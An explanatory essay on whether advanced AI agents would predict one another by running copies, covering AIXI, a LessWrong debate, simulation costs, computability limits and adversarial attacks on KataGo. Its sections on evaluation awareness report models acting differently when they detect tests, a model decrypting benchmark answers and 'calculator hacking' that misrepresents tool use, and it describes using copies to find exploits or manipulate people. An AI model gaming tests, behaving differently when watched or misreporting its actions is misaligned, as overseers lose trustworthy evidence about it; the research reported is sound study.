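# Running copies of AI agents to predict what they will do: when it is likely after an intelligence explosion

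## What is the question, and who first disagreed about it?

Running a copy of an AI agent is one way to find out what the agent will do. Suppose one agent is about to pay another for computing time to be supplied over the coming year, and the buyer has the seller's code. The buyer can run a copy of the seller, put it in a worrying situation, such as a rival customer offering double in the third month, and watch whether it still delivers. It can instead read the code and try to establish, without running it, that the seller will never break such a contract. Or it can ignore the code and rely on the seller's record and what it knows about sellers of the same make. The question is which of these methods very advanced agents would use. Their world would contain a great many simulations of agents by agents if they mostly ran copies, and almost none if they mostly had a better method.

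An agent, here, is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. It is nearly always software, either a program that somebody wrote or a trained network, whose behaviour depends on numbers (its weights) that training has adjusted. Running a copy of an agent, or simulating it in the strict sense, means executing its code or weights on an input of one's choosing. The agent that runs the copy is the simulator, and the agent it copies is the simulated agent. An episode is one run of the copy through one situation, from the start to a decision. How well an episode predicts the real event depends on its fidelity, which is how closely the copy and its made-up surroundings match the real agent and its surroundings. With the seller's code, the buyer can copy the seller exactly, but it still has to guess the rival's offer and whatever else the seller will have seen by the third month.

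Reading the code, or direct analysis, means working out an agent's behaviour from its code or weights without running them on sample inputs. Its strictest form is a mathematical proof. Going by the record means using a behavioural model, a predictor that takes less compute than a copy and that the buyer has learned from the agent's past or from general knowledge of it, much as a bank scores a borrower. The border between a model and a copy isn't perfectly sharp, since a model that reproduced every one of the seller's decisions in every situation would effectively be the seller's program.

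An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that they soon far exceed human ability. The question is about what happens afterward. There is little to argue about before then, because human engineers test programs by running them, and both sides of the original dispute assumed this.

### AIXI, and the claim that intelligence is simulation

The dispute began in 2010 under *Dreams of AIXI*, a post by the software engineer Jacob Cannell on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and the future of AI. Cannell argued that any sufficiently powerful intelligence will run enormous numbers of simulations, whatever its goals, and that we are therefore probably inside one. He based this on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent.

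AIXI is the work of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which dates from 2000. A fuller introduction by Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets the agent up as follows. Agent and world take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and receives a perception, part of which is a number, the reward. The agent does not know what world it is in, so it considers every program *q* that could be producing its perceptions and discards those that conflict with what it has perceived so far. Each survivor gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so that a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. This preference for short explanations comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. For every policy *p*, that is, every rule for choosing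 actions, AIXI then adds up

V(*p*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · R(*p*, *q*)

over all the surviving programs *q*, where R(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward that *p* would collect in the world *q*. It acts on the policy with the highest total.

The obvious way to get R(*p*, *q*) is to run *q*. If *q* describes a world with people or machines in it, running *q* runs them too. *Dreams of AIXI* depends on this step. In the comments, Cannell summarized his reasoning in three lines: perfect intelligence requires simulating the universe to high fidelity; as real intelligences approach that limit without reaching it, they will simulate at ever higher fidelity; hence "intelligence is simulation". He used "intelligence" to mean the capacity to model and predict one's environment, so the conclusion sounds less strange than it does at first.

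The middle step is the weakest. The formula specifies which quantity AIXI maximises, but not how to compute it. You can sum the integers from 1 to 1,000 by adding them one at a time or by using a formula that takes three operations, and both methods give 500,500. Similarly, an agent might come close to AIXI's choices using very different methods. Much of the later dispute between the two sides was about whether such shortcuts exist for predicting agents, and the definition of AIXI doesn't settle that.

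AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program that finishes can carry out the sum. Hutter therefore built a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* that take at most time *t* per cycle. Its computation time grows as *t* · 2^*l*. At a length of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are already about 10^30 candidates. AIXI*tl* also requires a system for finding proofs. It admits a program only with a proof that the program never overestimates the reward it will get, and then runs the programs it has admitted. So the bounded version of Cannell's ideal relies both on running programs and on proving things about them without running them.

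Cannell conceded much of this. When a commenter objected that nobody would ever use AIXI, since a more efficient algorithm would always get more done, he agreed that it was a limit theorem and "a dumb algorithm". He instead expected a range of approximate methods, from detailed physical simulation to statistical patterns learned from data, and he called all of them simulation. This usage makes thought itself, and any behavioural model, a form of simulation. The claim that advanced agents will simulate then becomes very hard to deny, but much less follows from it about how many copies they will run.

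Later work has made AIXI a less reliable guide for this purpose. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that AIXI's performance depends on the reference machine that defines program length, and that a bad choice can leave it permanently biased. AIXI also has trouble predicting agents like itself. It considers only worlds that programs can compute, at least by successive approximation, and AIXI itself falls outside that class, so none of the worlds it considers contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that two such agents that meet therefore have no guarantee of ever predicting each other correctly. One repair gives the agents a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that themselves consult the device. Meulemans and colleagues extend this idea to agents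 that count themselves as part of the world they predict. These agents are also idealised, however, and the original model, which Cannell reasoned from, does not cover agents predicting their equals.

### The exchange with rhollerith

The argument about running copies started as an aside in the comments on *Dreams of AIXI*, where people were discussing whether an AI could have a test that keeps it from creating persons inside its own predictions. Cannell thought the idea hopeless. He wrote that the only way to know fully what a program will do is to simulate all of it, which amounts to making a copy.

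A commenter called rhollerith replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent will practically never need to know fully what a program will do. The owner of a chess program wants it to make only legal moves and to win or draw as often as possible. The owner of a program that keeps bank balances wants it to refuse unauthorised transactions, leave an audit trail for every transaction, and never create or destroy money. Each list is short, and one can check the items on it without running the program. Programmers do spend much of their time running and testing their work, but rhollerith said this is because too few people can write a program together with a proof that it is correct, a limitation superintelligences would not have.

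Cannell answered that this wasn't true even of existing engineering, since anyone who builds a graphics chip with three billion transistors has to simulate it in detail and eventually build it. But rhollerith had already granted the point for human engineers, and gave a probability of 0.9 that running and simulating would stay in heavy use for as long as civilisation depends on human designers. After that, rhollerith predicted, a superintelligence interested in a program or chip would almost certainly not bother to run it, however complicated the design and whatever it wanted to know, because it would have better ways to find out.

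Cannell then argued from physics that a perfect simulation of a physical system needs a quantum computer with at least as many qubits as the system and at least as much time and energy, so only building a thing can give certainty about it. This may be right about aeroplanes and chips, but it has little force for an agent that is itself a program, since anyone with the code can make an exact copy. According to another reply in the thread, building and testing don't give certainty either, because one can rarely test every input.

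Two of Cannell's arguments do apply to programs. One is about speed. Cannell wrote that, for an arbitrary program and a particular input, no general method will predict the output while being both simpler and faster than the program itself. The most efficient way to be certain of the complete output is then to run the program. He offered no proof, only the remark that anything else would be a magical shortcut around the theorems of complexity theory. rhollerith accepted the claim but denied that it mattered, since almost nobody will want the complete output. Agents would instead make causal models of one another, good enough to predict the relevant properties of behaviour. Cannell's claim is also limited to general methods. It rules out one method that beats every program, but allows for quick ways to predict particular programs.

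Cannell's other argument, which uses rhollerith's own chess example, is that a copy of an agent gives you an advantage over it. In that example, rhollerith had asked whether it isn't enough to know that a chess program will follow the rules and win. Cannell replied that with a perfect copy of your chess program he could build a better one in a few more lines of code. He didn't explain how, but before each move the new program could try its options on the copy, see how the copy responds, try its options again from there, and pick a line that ends well. If a typical position has thirty legal moves, a program without a copy has to consider up to 30^6 lines of play, or 729 million, to look three moves ahead for each side. If the copy always responds to a given position in the same way, only the program's own choices vary, which leaves 30^3 lines, or 27,000, though the program must run the copy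 for each response. The advantage is primarily against that one opponent, so the argument doesn't show that the new program would be "strictly better" at chess in general. Still, it is a real advantage, and no list of properties such as "plays legal moves" would provide it.

He thought the same held for minds. Someone who could accurately simulate less intelligent people could move them about like chess pieces. If he had a perfect simulation of rhollerith, he wrote, he would show it millions of possible posts and send the one that convinced it. Persuading one person this way would take millions of simulated episodes, which suggests how a world could fill up with copies even if few agents had any reason to run them. Cannell expected many AIs, from different teams, companies and nations, to compete economically with one another and with humans. He thought the physics of computation made it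 unlikely that a single AI would race ahead and leave nobody worth predicting.

rhollerith was not persuaded by any of this and expected "almost no simulations of agents by agents after the intelligence explosion". Agents would still run, but hardly anyone would run a copy of one just to see what it would do.

### A program that nobody ran

In the thread, Cannell appealed to the halting theorem, which says that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. rhollerith replied that designers do not pick their programs at random. Some programs, even quite small ones, are impossible to understand, but a designer who wants to understand the result will not choose one of them. The designer can choose a program that sorts its input, or adds it up, and know that it does so without ever having run it.

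To make the point, rhollerith wrote a short function in the programming language Scheme that adds up a list of numbers, said it had never been run, and offered Cannell ten dollars for an input on which it would fail to stop or fail to do its job. The function returns zero for an empty list. For any other list, it adds the first number to the sum of the rest, which it finds by calling itself on the rest. A third commenter, wnoise, immediately suggested a circular list. Each link in a Scheme list holds an item and points to the next link, and the last link can point back to the first. The function never reaches the end of such a list, so it never stops.

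rhollerith conceded the catch, and repaired the claim by restricting it to a version of Scheme without circular lists. A reply came back that this was why humans would go on needing debuggers, to which rhollerith retorted that wnoise had not used one. Both remarks are fair. wnoise found the flaw by direct analysis, and a tester who ran the function on a thousand ordinary lists would have found nothing. On the other hand, a confident and competent author had misjudged a function of a few lines, because the claim about it rested on an assumption about the inputs that nobody had stated. An agent is a good deal longer than that function, and the world supplies its inputs.

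### Where they talked past each other

Cannell and rhollerith disagreed partly about what counts as simulation. Cannell included patterns learned from data, at one end of a range of simulation methods. rhollerith gave statistical machine learning as an example of what had been replacing simulation, because it "does not involve the simulation of anything". If advanced agents predict one another with learned behavioural models, both Cannell and rhollerith could claim to have been right. If simulation strictly means running a copy, that outcome would favour rhollerith.

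Other differences are substantive. One is between predicting an agent's full output and predicting a property, which is a limited fact about its behaviour such as "never breaks this contract". Cannell's argument about speed concerns the full output and rhollerith's short lists consist of properties, so both can be correct. It therefore matters how often an agent needs each kind of prediction. For example, an owner who wants a chess program to play by the rules needs to predict a property, while an opponent would like to know its exact next move.

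They also had different numbers of inputs in mind. Cannell complained that the talk of proofs missed his point, because he wanted to know what a system does in at least one given situation, such as how an aeroplane flies at 20,000 feet or what a graphics program draws from a particular scene. Proofs cover a large set of inputs, often all of them, and he assumed that this takes far more work. The buyer in the contract case could ask either kind of question. Whether the seller will deliver if a rival offers double in the third month is a question about one situation, and one episode of good fidelity may settle it. "The seller will never pass on my data" is a claim about every situation the seller could meet. A single proof would establish it, but no number of episodes would if there are more possible situations than episodes. Cannell's assumption that covering all inputs takes more work than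 covering one doesn't always hold. A reader of the Scheme function can see that it handles every ordinary list correctly, and would need longer to add up one list of a million numbers.

The remaining difference is where the agent comes from. Cannell reasoned about an arbitrary program, and rhollerith about one whose designer had meant it to be understood. The argument from design is a good one, but it covers only the designer's own creations. Yet rhollerith also claimed that a superintelligence that came across somebody else's program, even in executable form, would not need to run it. The thread contains hardly any argument for this beyond rhollerith's expectation that a superintelligence would have techniques that involve neither proofs nor running the program, which rhollerith preferred not to have to imagine. Cannell replied that imagining such things does not make them exist. Soon afterwards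 rhollerith left the discussion, saying that nobody else seemed interested in it. In the contract case, a seller whose makers want customers to trust it may well be designed to be understood, but a rival with something to hide has good reason not to be.

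## What does it take to predict an agent by running a copy?

Suppose the buyer wants to know whether the seller will still deliver if a rival offers double in the third month. To find out by running a copy of the seller, the buyer must collect everything that will affect the seller's decision, simulate the situation, run the copy in it and see what it does. If the decision depends partly on chance, the buyer must do this many times. Mistakes are easy to miss, because a copy that lacks something important will usually still produce a decision.

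### From the code to a prediction

What the buyer has to collect depends on the kind of agent. For a language model, *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists the architecture, the weights, the initial prompt and sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. An agent built on such a model usually also has a memory, such as notes from earlier dealings, and tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. Two sellers with identical weights may treat the buyer differently if only one has a note that the buyer paid late last year.

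Memory is the part most likely to be missing, since it keeps changing. A copy made on the day of signing won't contain anything the seller writes down over the next three months, and if the seller keeps training, its weights will change too. The buyer can ask for a fresh copy later or simulate the three months, which takes more compute and more guesswork.

Next, the buyer has to simulate the seller's situation, including the rival's offer, the seller's other orders and a response to every tool call the copy makes. If the copy orders hardware from a real supplier, the simulation affects the events it is supposed to predict. If the buyer makes up the supplier's reply instead, the real supplier might have replied differently. Even a perfect copy only shows what the seller would do in the simulated situation. For example, the buyer may learn that the seller would turn down double the price, when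 the rival is going to offer triple.

Running the copy takes time. If the seller needs ten minutes to decide, a copy that starts at the same moment on the same kind of machine also needs ten minutes, so the prediction comes no sooner than the decision itself. The buyer therefore needs faster hardware or has to run the copy before the real offer is known. The buyer could run copies on 200 versions of the offer in advance, then look up the result for the version closest to the real one. The 200 copies can run side by side, so they take no longer than one, but they use 200 times as much computing power.

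A chess program's decision is easy to identify because the program outputs a move. It is harder to tell whether a seller kept a contract over weeks of messages and transactions, and simulators mostly use another program, a grader, to judge this. When the behaviour is rare, the grader's false reports can outnumber its true ones. If the seller breaks the contract in one episode out of a million and the grader wrongly reports a breach in one out of 10,000, there will be about a hundred false reports for every true one.

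Finally, an agent's choices may depend partly on chance. Much of the randomness in software comes from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, so a simulator with that value can reproduce the agent's "random" choices exactly. Otherwise, the simulator can run the copy many times to estimate how often the agent makes each choice. But a buyer who knows that the seller defects exactly 30% of the time in some situation still doesn't know whether it will defect this time.

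### One episode or three million

If an agent is deterministic and whoever runs the copy knows the agent's situation completely, one episode is enough to predict what the agent will do. Otherwise, the compute needed depends on how many episodes it takes to get a usable prediction.

Let *p* be the true frequency of some behaviour, such as a breach of contract, over a given mix of situations. If the simulator runs *N* independent episodes, the share of them with a breach is an estimate of *p*, with a standard error of

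√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

For *p* = 0.3 and *N* = 1,000 this is about 0.014, so the estimate will normally fall between 27% and 33%. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. The error doesn't depend on the agent's size or complexity, so a thousand episodes are as informative about a network with a trillion weights as about a ten-line program, though each of the network's episodes takes more computation. The great advantage of running copies is that the simulator doesn't have to understand anything about how the agent works.

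Running copies works least well for predicting rare behaviour, which takes many episodes to observe. If each episode has a small probability *p* of containing a breach, the chance that *N* independent episodes contain none is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*pN*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *N* ≈ 3/*p*, the number of episodes the simulator needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach. For a breach that happens once in a million episodes, that is about three million episodes. Estimating the rate accurately takes more. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of *p* takes about 100/*p* episodes, or 100 million in this example.

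To illustrate the choice between methods, suppose that an episode costs $1, and that for $500,000 the buyer could instead have the code analysed to determine, for every input, whether the seller can break the contract. These prices are invented, and such an analysis may not exist at any price.

| What the buyer wants to know | Episodes | Cost of running copies | Cost of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
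| What the seller will do in one known situation | 1 | $1 | $500,000 |
| Whether it has a one-in-a-million breach | about 3 million | about $3 million | $500,000 |
| How frequent that breach is, to within a tenth | about 100 million | about $100 million | $500,000 |

For the single decision, analysis would cost far more than running a copy. For the rare breach, it would cost a sixth as much as running the episodes. If a hundred customers split the cost of the analysis, each pays $5,000, and running copies is cheaper only for questions that need fewer than 5,000 episodes. In general, running copies is cheaper when *N* · *c* is less than *A*/*k*, where *N* is the number of episodes, *c* the cost of each episode, *A* the cost of the analysis and *k* the number of times someone uses it. Cheap computing after an intelligence explosion wouldn't change this by itself, because if the prices of an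 episode and an analysis both fell a thousandfold, the same method would still be cheaper.

Customers could also share the three million episodes, at $30,000 each, so analysis is not the only method whose results can be reused. But the results of those episodes apply only to the mix of situations that the simulator drew from. A customer in another line of business would need new episodes, whereas an analysis that covers every input would still apply.

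The mix matters even more when somebody is choosing the inputs. A breach that happens in one ordinary case out of a million will happen every time if a rival finds out which case triggers it. A simulator that expects this should search for bad cases instead of drawing them at random. It may also be able to draw dangerous situations more often and correct for the bias afterwards, or use mechanistic estimates, which deduce the rate of a rare behaviour from a network's weights. The simplest method needs three million episodes, but a simulator using these other methods might need far fewer.

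### How well simulated use predicts real use

AI developers already run their models in staged situations before release. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic relied on an automated audit of the model's behaviour and on monitoring of its use inside the company. Government evaluators do similar work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants at an AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

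Such tests show what a model can be made to do, but they were not designed to measure how often it will do it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to estimate that rate in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, the team ran the same graders on real conversations with it and compared the two sets of rates. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

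Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the older method.

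However, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its advantage lay in the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by at least half, where it came closer for 8. Assuming no change is about the simplest behavioural model possible, and it was hard to beat as long as the new agent resembled the old one.

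The largest miss was for what the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. OpenAI had the exact weights of its own model, which is the best case for running a copy. Even so, when the team separated the sources of error, the worst misses came mainly from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. The use of old conversations mattered less, even though people may ask a new model for different things. With perfect surroundings, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

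Tools make an agent's surroundings much harder to imitate. An agent that writes software may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each reply depends on files and services outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause damage, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff. When a third model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the one made with the basic simulator only 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The share rose to 49.5% when the team gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

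OpenAI had more to go on than most simulators would, because it held records of real use and most of what it wanted to predict was ordinary conversations. If a rival has never doubled its offer in the third month, the buyer in the contract case has no record of that situation and would have to make it up. A million ordinary conversations also don't help much with predicting rare disasters. As the OpenAI team points out, a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of one million.

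### Agents that recognise a test

A copy may notice that its surroundings are artificial. If it then acts differently, the simulator learns how the agent behaves in simulations rather than in the real world.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest did best. Because the study asked the models directly, it doesn't show whether they consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of the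 distinction inside the networks as well. In all six models it studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

The evidence conflicts on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) brings together several earlier results. In one experiment, adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or deleting them, changed how often the model acted covertly. In another, with openly available models, the same kind of change had small effects at most. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

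Results from the newest models give more reason for concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, tested two of Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line that called the task a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic's own audit supports this concern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found that in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic did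 not report the size or direction of the effect.

Agents can behave worse in tests than in real use, even though one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this at OpenAI in long tasks where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models handled these less well in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction. So a simulator can't just mark every result down by a fixed amount, but would need to know what the copy believes the test is about.

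Sometimes the agent exploits the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

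One way for a simulator to respond is to make the simulated surroundings harder to tell apart from real ones. In the OpenAI study, a detector classified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, because the simulations began with what real users had written. Only differences that the agent can detect cause trouble, so a simulation doesn't need to convince the agent that it is real. An agent that suspects a test everywhere, including in real life, will behave the same in both settings, and the prediction will hold.

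The simulator also controls the copy. It can start every episode from the same saved state, so the copy never accumulates clues from one run to the next. With access to the weights, it can also alter the copy's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had installed the behaviour themselves. Such an adjustment also makes the copy a slightly different agent, and the simulator has to trust that nothing else changed.

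More realistic surroundings make every episode more expensive. The dollar in the example above might pay for running the seller, but a seller that can spot a fake also needs plausible customers, suppliers and news. If the customers and suppliers are agents too, one episode may contain a dozen simulated agents instead of one. The OpenAI simulation already needed a second model to simulate the tools. The added cost should make simulations rarer, but each one would contain more agents. Agents can come to recognize simulations without anyone intending it, and an agent that deliberately tries to defeat simulation would raise the cost further.

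### The opponent that practised on a copy of KataGo

Cannell claimed that a copy of a chess program would let him easily write a strictly better one. This is simpler to test, because the whole situation is a board position, which the simulator can copy exactly. Twelve years later, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) in effect tested this in Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

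KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search that uses the network to look ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. They trained a new program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it ran the copy to get KataGo's moves, much as in the chess example.

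The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then added a rule to KataGo that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against that version.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired version, found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually failed to detect the danger until a move or so before the end. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo at ten million visits, which takes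 more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of what KataGo had needed.

So Cannell was right that a copy can give a decisive advantage over the agent it copies. "Strictly better" was wrong, since the adversary loses to human amateurs. "Easily" is also doubtful, because training the adversary took a lot of compute, although only about a seventh of what it would take to train another KataGo.

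The experiments also suggest that a copy may not need to be perfect. In most of them, the adversary consulted only KataGo's network and ignored the search that KataGo would do in a real game. Simulating the search as well would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits, which is 4,096 for an opponent that uses 4,096 visits. The full simulation helped the first adversary a lot. Against KataGo with eight visits, it won 88% of games with the full simulation and 15% without. The second, stronger adversary won with the partial copy, and a full simulation brought no improvement at up to 128 visits. Beyond that, the full simulation required too much computation to test properly.

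Finding the weakness took a great many runs of the copy, but once it was known, a short description was enough to exploit it without a copy. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without any help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that it had never practised on. If advanced agents treat one another this way, they will run simulations mostly to look for weaknesses that nobody has yet described.

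This assumes that the weaknesses exist, and a superintelligence might have fewer of them than KataGo. KataGo's developers tried to remove this one by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary stopped winning, but after more training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A new adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against a later KataGo with still more of this training. A program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer, also proved vulnerable, losing 78% of games at the same number of visits.

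The third defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender was trained to beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary was then trained to beat the defender. The final adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits and used about a quarter as much computing as the defender. An adversary from outside these rounds used less than 5% as much computing as the defender and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that stopping a known attack takes little computing, but that none of their defences stops new attacks. The 4% result suggests that training and search together can greatly increase the computing needed to find a new attack, and enough of both might make finding one impractical.

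In all these experiments, the defender did not change while the attacker practised against it. A real agent could change whenever it learned of an attack, and its opponents' copies would then be out of date. They would have to obtain the new version and run it again, so an arms race between agents that keep changing could require far more simulations than a single attack on a fixed agent.

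## Does computing theory rule out a quicker way than running the program?

Cannell thought that a general method for predicting programs faster than they run would be a magical shortcut around the theorems of complexity theory. Some of those theorems support his view, but they concern methods that must work for every program, or programs that must give the right output on every input. The buyer in the contract case needs to predict only one seller, and usually to answer only one question about it.

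### What no method can decide

Cannell had appealed to the halting theorem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program *H* could solve the halting problem, meaning that it could correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Then someone could write a program *D* that takes any program's code and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. If *H* outputs "stops", *D* loops forever, and if *H* outputs "never stops", *D* stops. When *D* is given its own code, *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so no such *H* can exist.

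Running a program has the same limit as analysing it. Someone who runs a program that never stops could wait a billion years and still not know whether it was about to stop. The problem disappears if the agent has a deadline. If the seller has ten minutes to reply to an offer, running a copy of it for ten minutes will show whether it does.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends Turing's result to the rest of a program's behaviour. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is never breaking the contract. For any program *a* and any input *i*, we can build a seller that runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then breaks the contract. This seller breaks the contract exactly when *a* stops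 on *i*. A method that could judge every possible seller would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

The buyer can still find out whether a particular seller keeps its contracts. A method that sometimes outputs "don't know" can be right whenever it outputs yes or no, and Rice's theorem doesn't limit how well it does with the sellers that people actually build. A cautious buyer can treat "don't know" as a no and choose another seller, which gives sellers' makers a reason to write code that the method can handle. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that Rice's theorem rules out understanding programs in general, but that people did know how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work. With neural networks, he writes, for the most part all we can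 do is look at inputs and outputs. That describes present methods and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. A machine with fixed memory has a finite number of states, and in principle checking them all could settle any question about its behaviour. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) possible states, so the obstacle for real agents is the time this would take.

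It can also be impossible to prove what a single program will do. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and stop only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove this from those axioms. A seller that breaks the contract only if such a search succeeds would be safe in practice, but nobody could prove that from the axioms. Running copies wouldn't settle the question either, though nobody is likely to build such a seller by accident.

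### How much time a predictor can save

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which is roughly that programs can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, a program can solve some problems in *n*³ steps, where *n* is the length of the input, that no program can solve in *n*² steps. The usual proof is about predicting programs, so it is directly relevant to Cannell's claim.

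Suppose a predictor *F* takes a program, an input and a number *t*, and always finds out in at most *t*/2 steps what the program will have output after *t* steps. Then we can build a program *D* that takes the code of any program and sets *t* to the cube of the code's length. *D* uses *F* to predict whether that program, given its own code, will output "yes" within *t* steps, and then outputs the opposite. *D* does little besides run *F*, so it finishes within *t* steps if its code is long enough, and we can pad the code with blanks to make it so. When *D* receives its own code, it therefore outputs the opposite of what *F* predicted. So no predictor that is right about every program can always save half the time, or, by the same argument, even a tenth of it.

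This is the theorem Cannell needed, and it requires no unproved assumptions. We can conclude much less from it about a particular seller, because the program that *F* fails to predict quickly in the proof contains *F* itself, and the proof doesn't establish how many other programs *F* can predict quickly. An agent that knew its predictor's code could use the same trick deliberately, but most programs don't.

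The theorem also has no bearing on a single decision. For any one program and input, some very short program outputs the right prediction at once, because it contains only the answer. The buyer may be unable to tell which short program that is, but because it exists, "no faster method" only makes sense as a claim about a whole range of inputs. The hierarchy theorem shows how to construct particular programs that have no much faster equivalent over their whole range. Even that result is about worst cases, so a program that gave the right output on 99% of inputs in a fraction of the time would not contradict it.

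Running a program is not always the quickest way to find its output, because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his speedup theorem. In one version, for every program that solves the problem, there is another that needs only *s* steps where the first needs at least 2^*s*, on all but a finite number of inputs. A third improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem gives the buyer little practical help, because the problems are artificial, no general procedure finds the faster programs, and the exceptions might include every input short enough to matter.

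Removing wasted steps is a better way to save computation. Much code takes more steps than it needs, and a buyer could rewrite the seller's code to reach the same decisions in fewer steps. The buyer would still be running a copy of the seller's agent.

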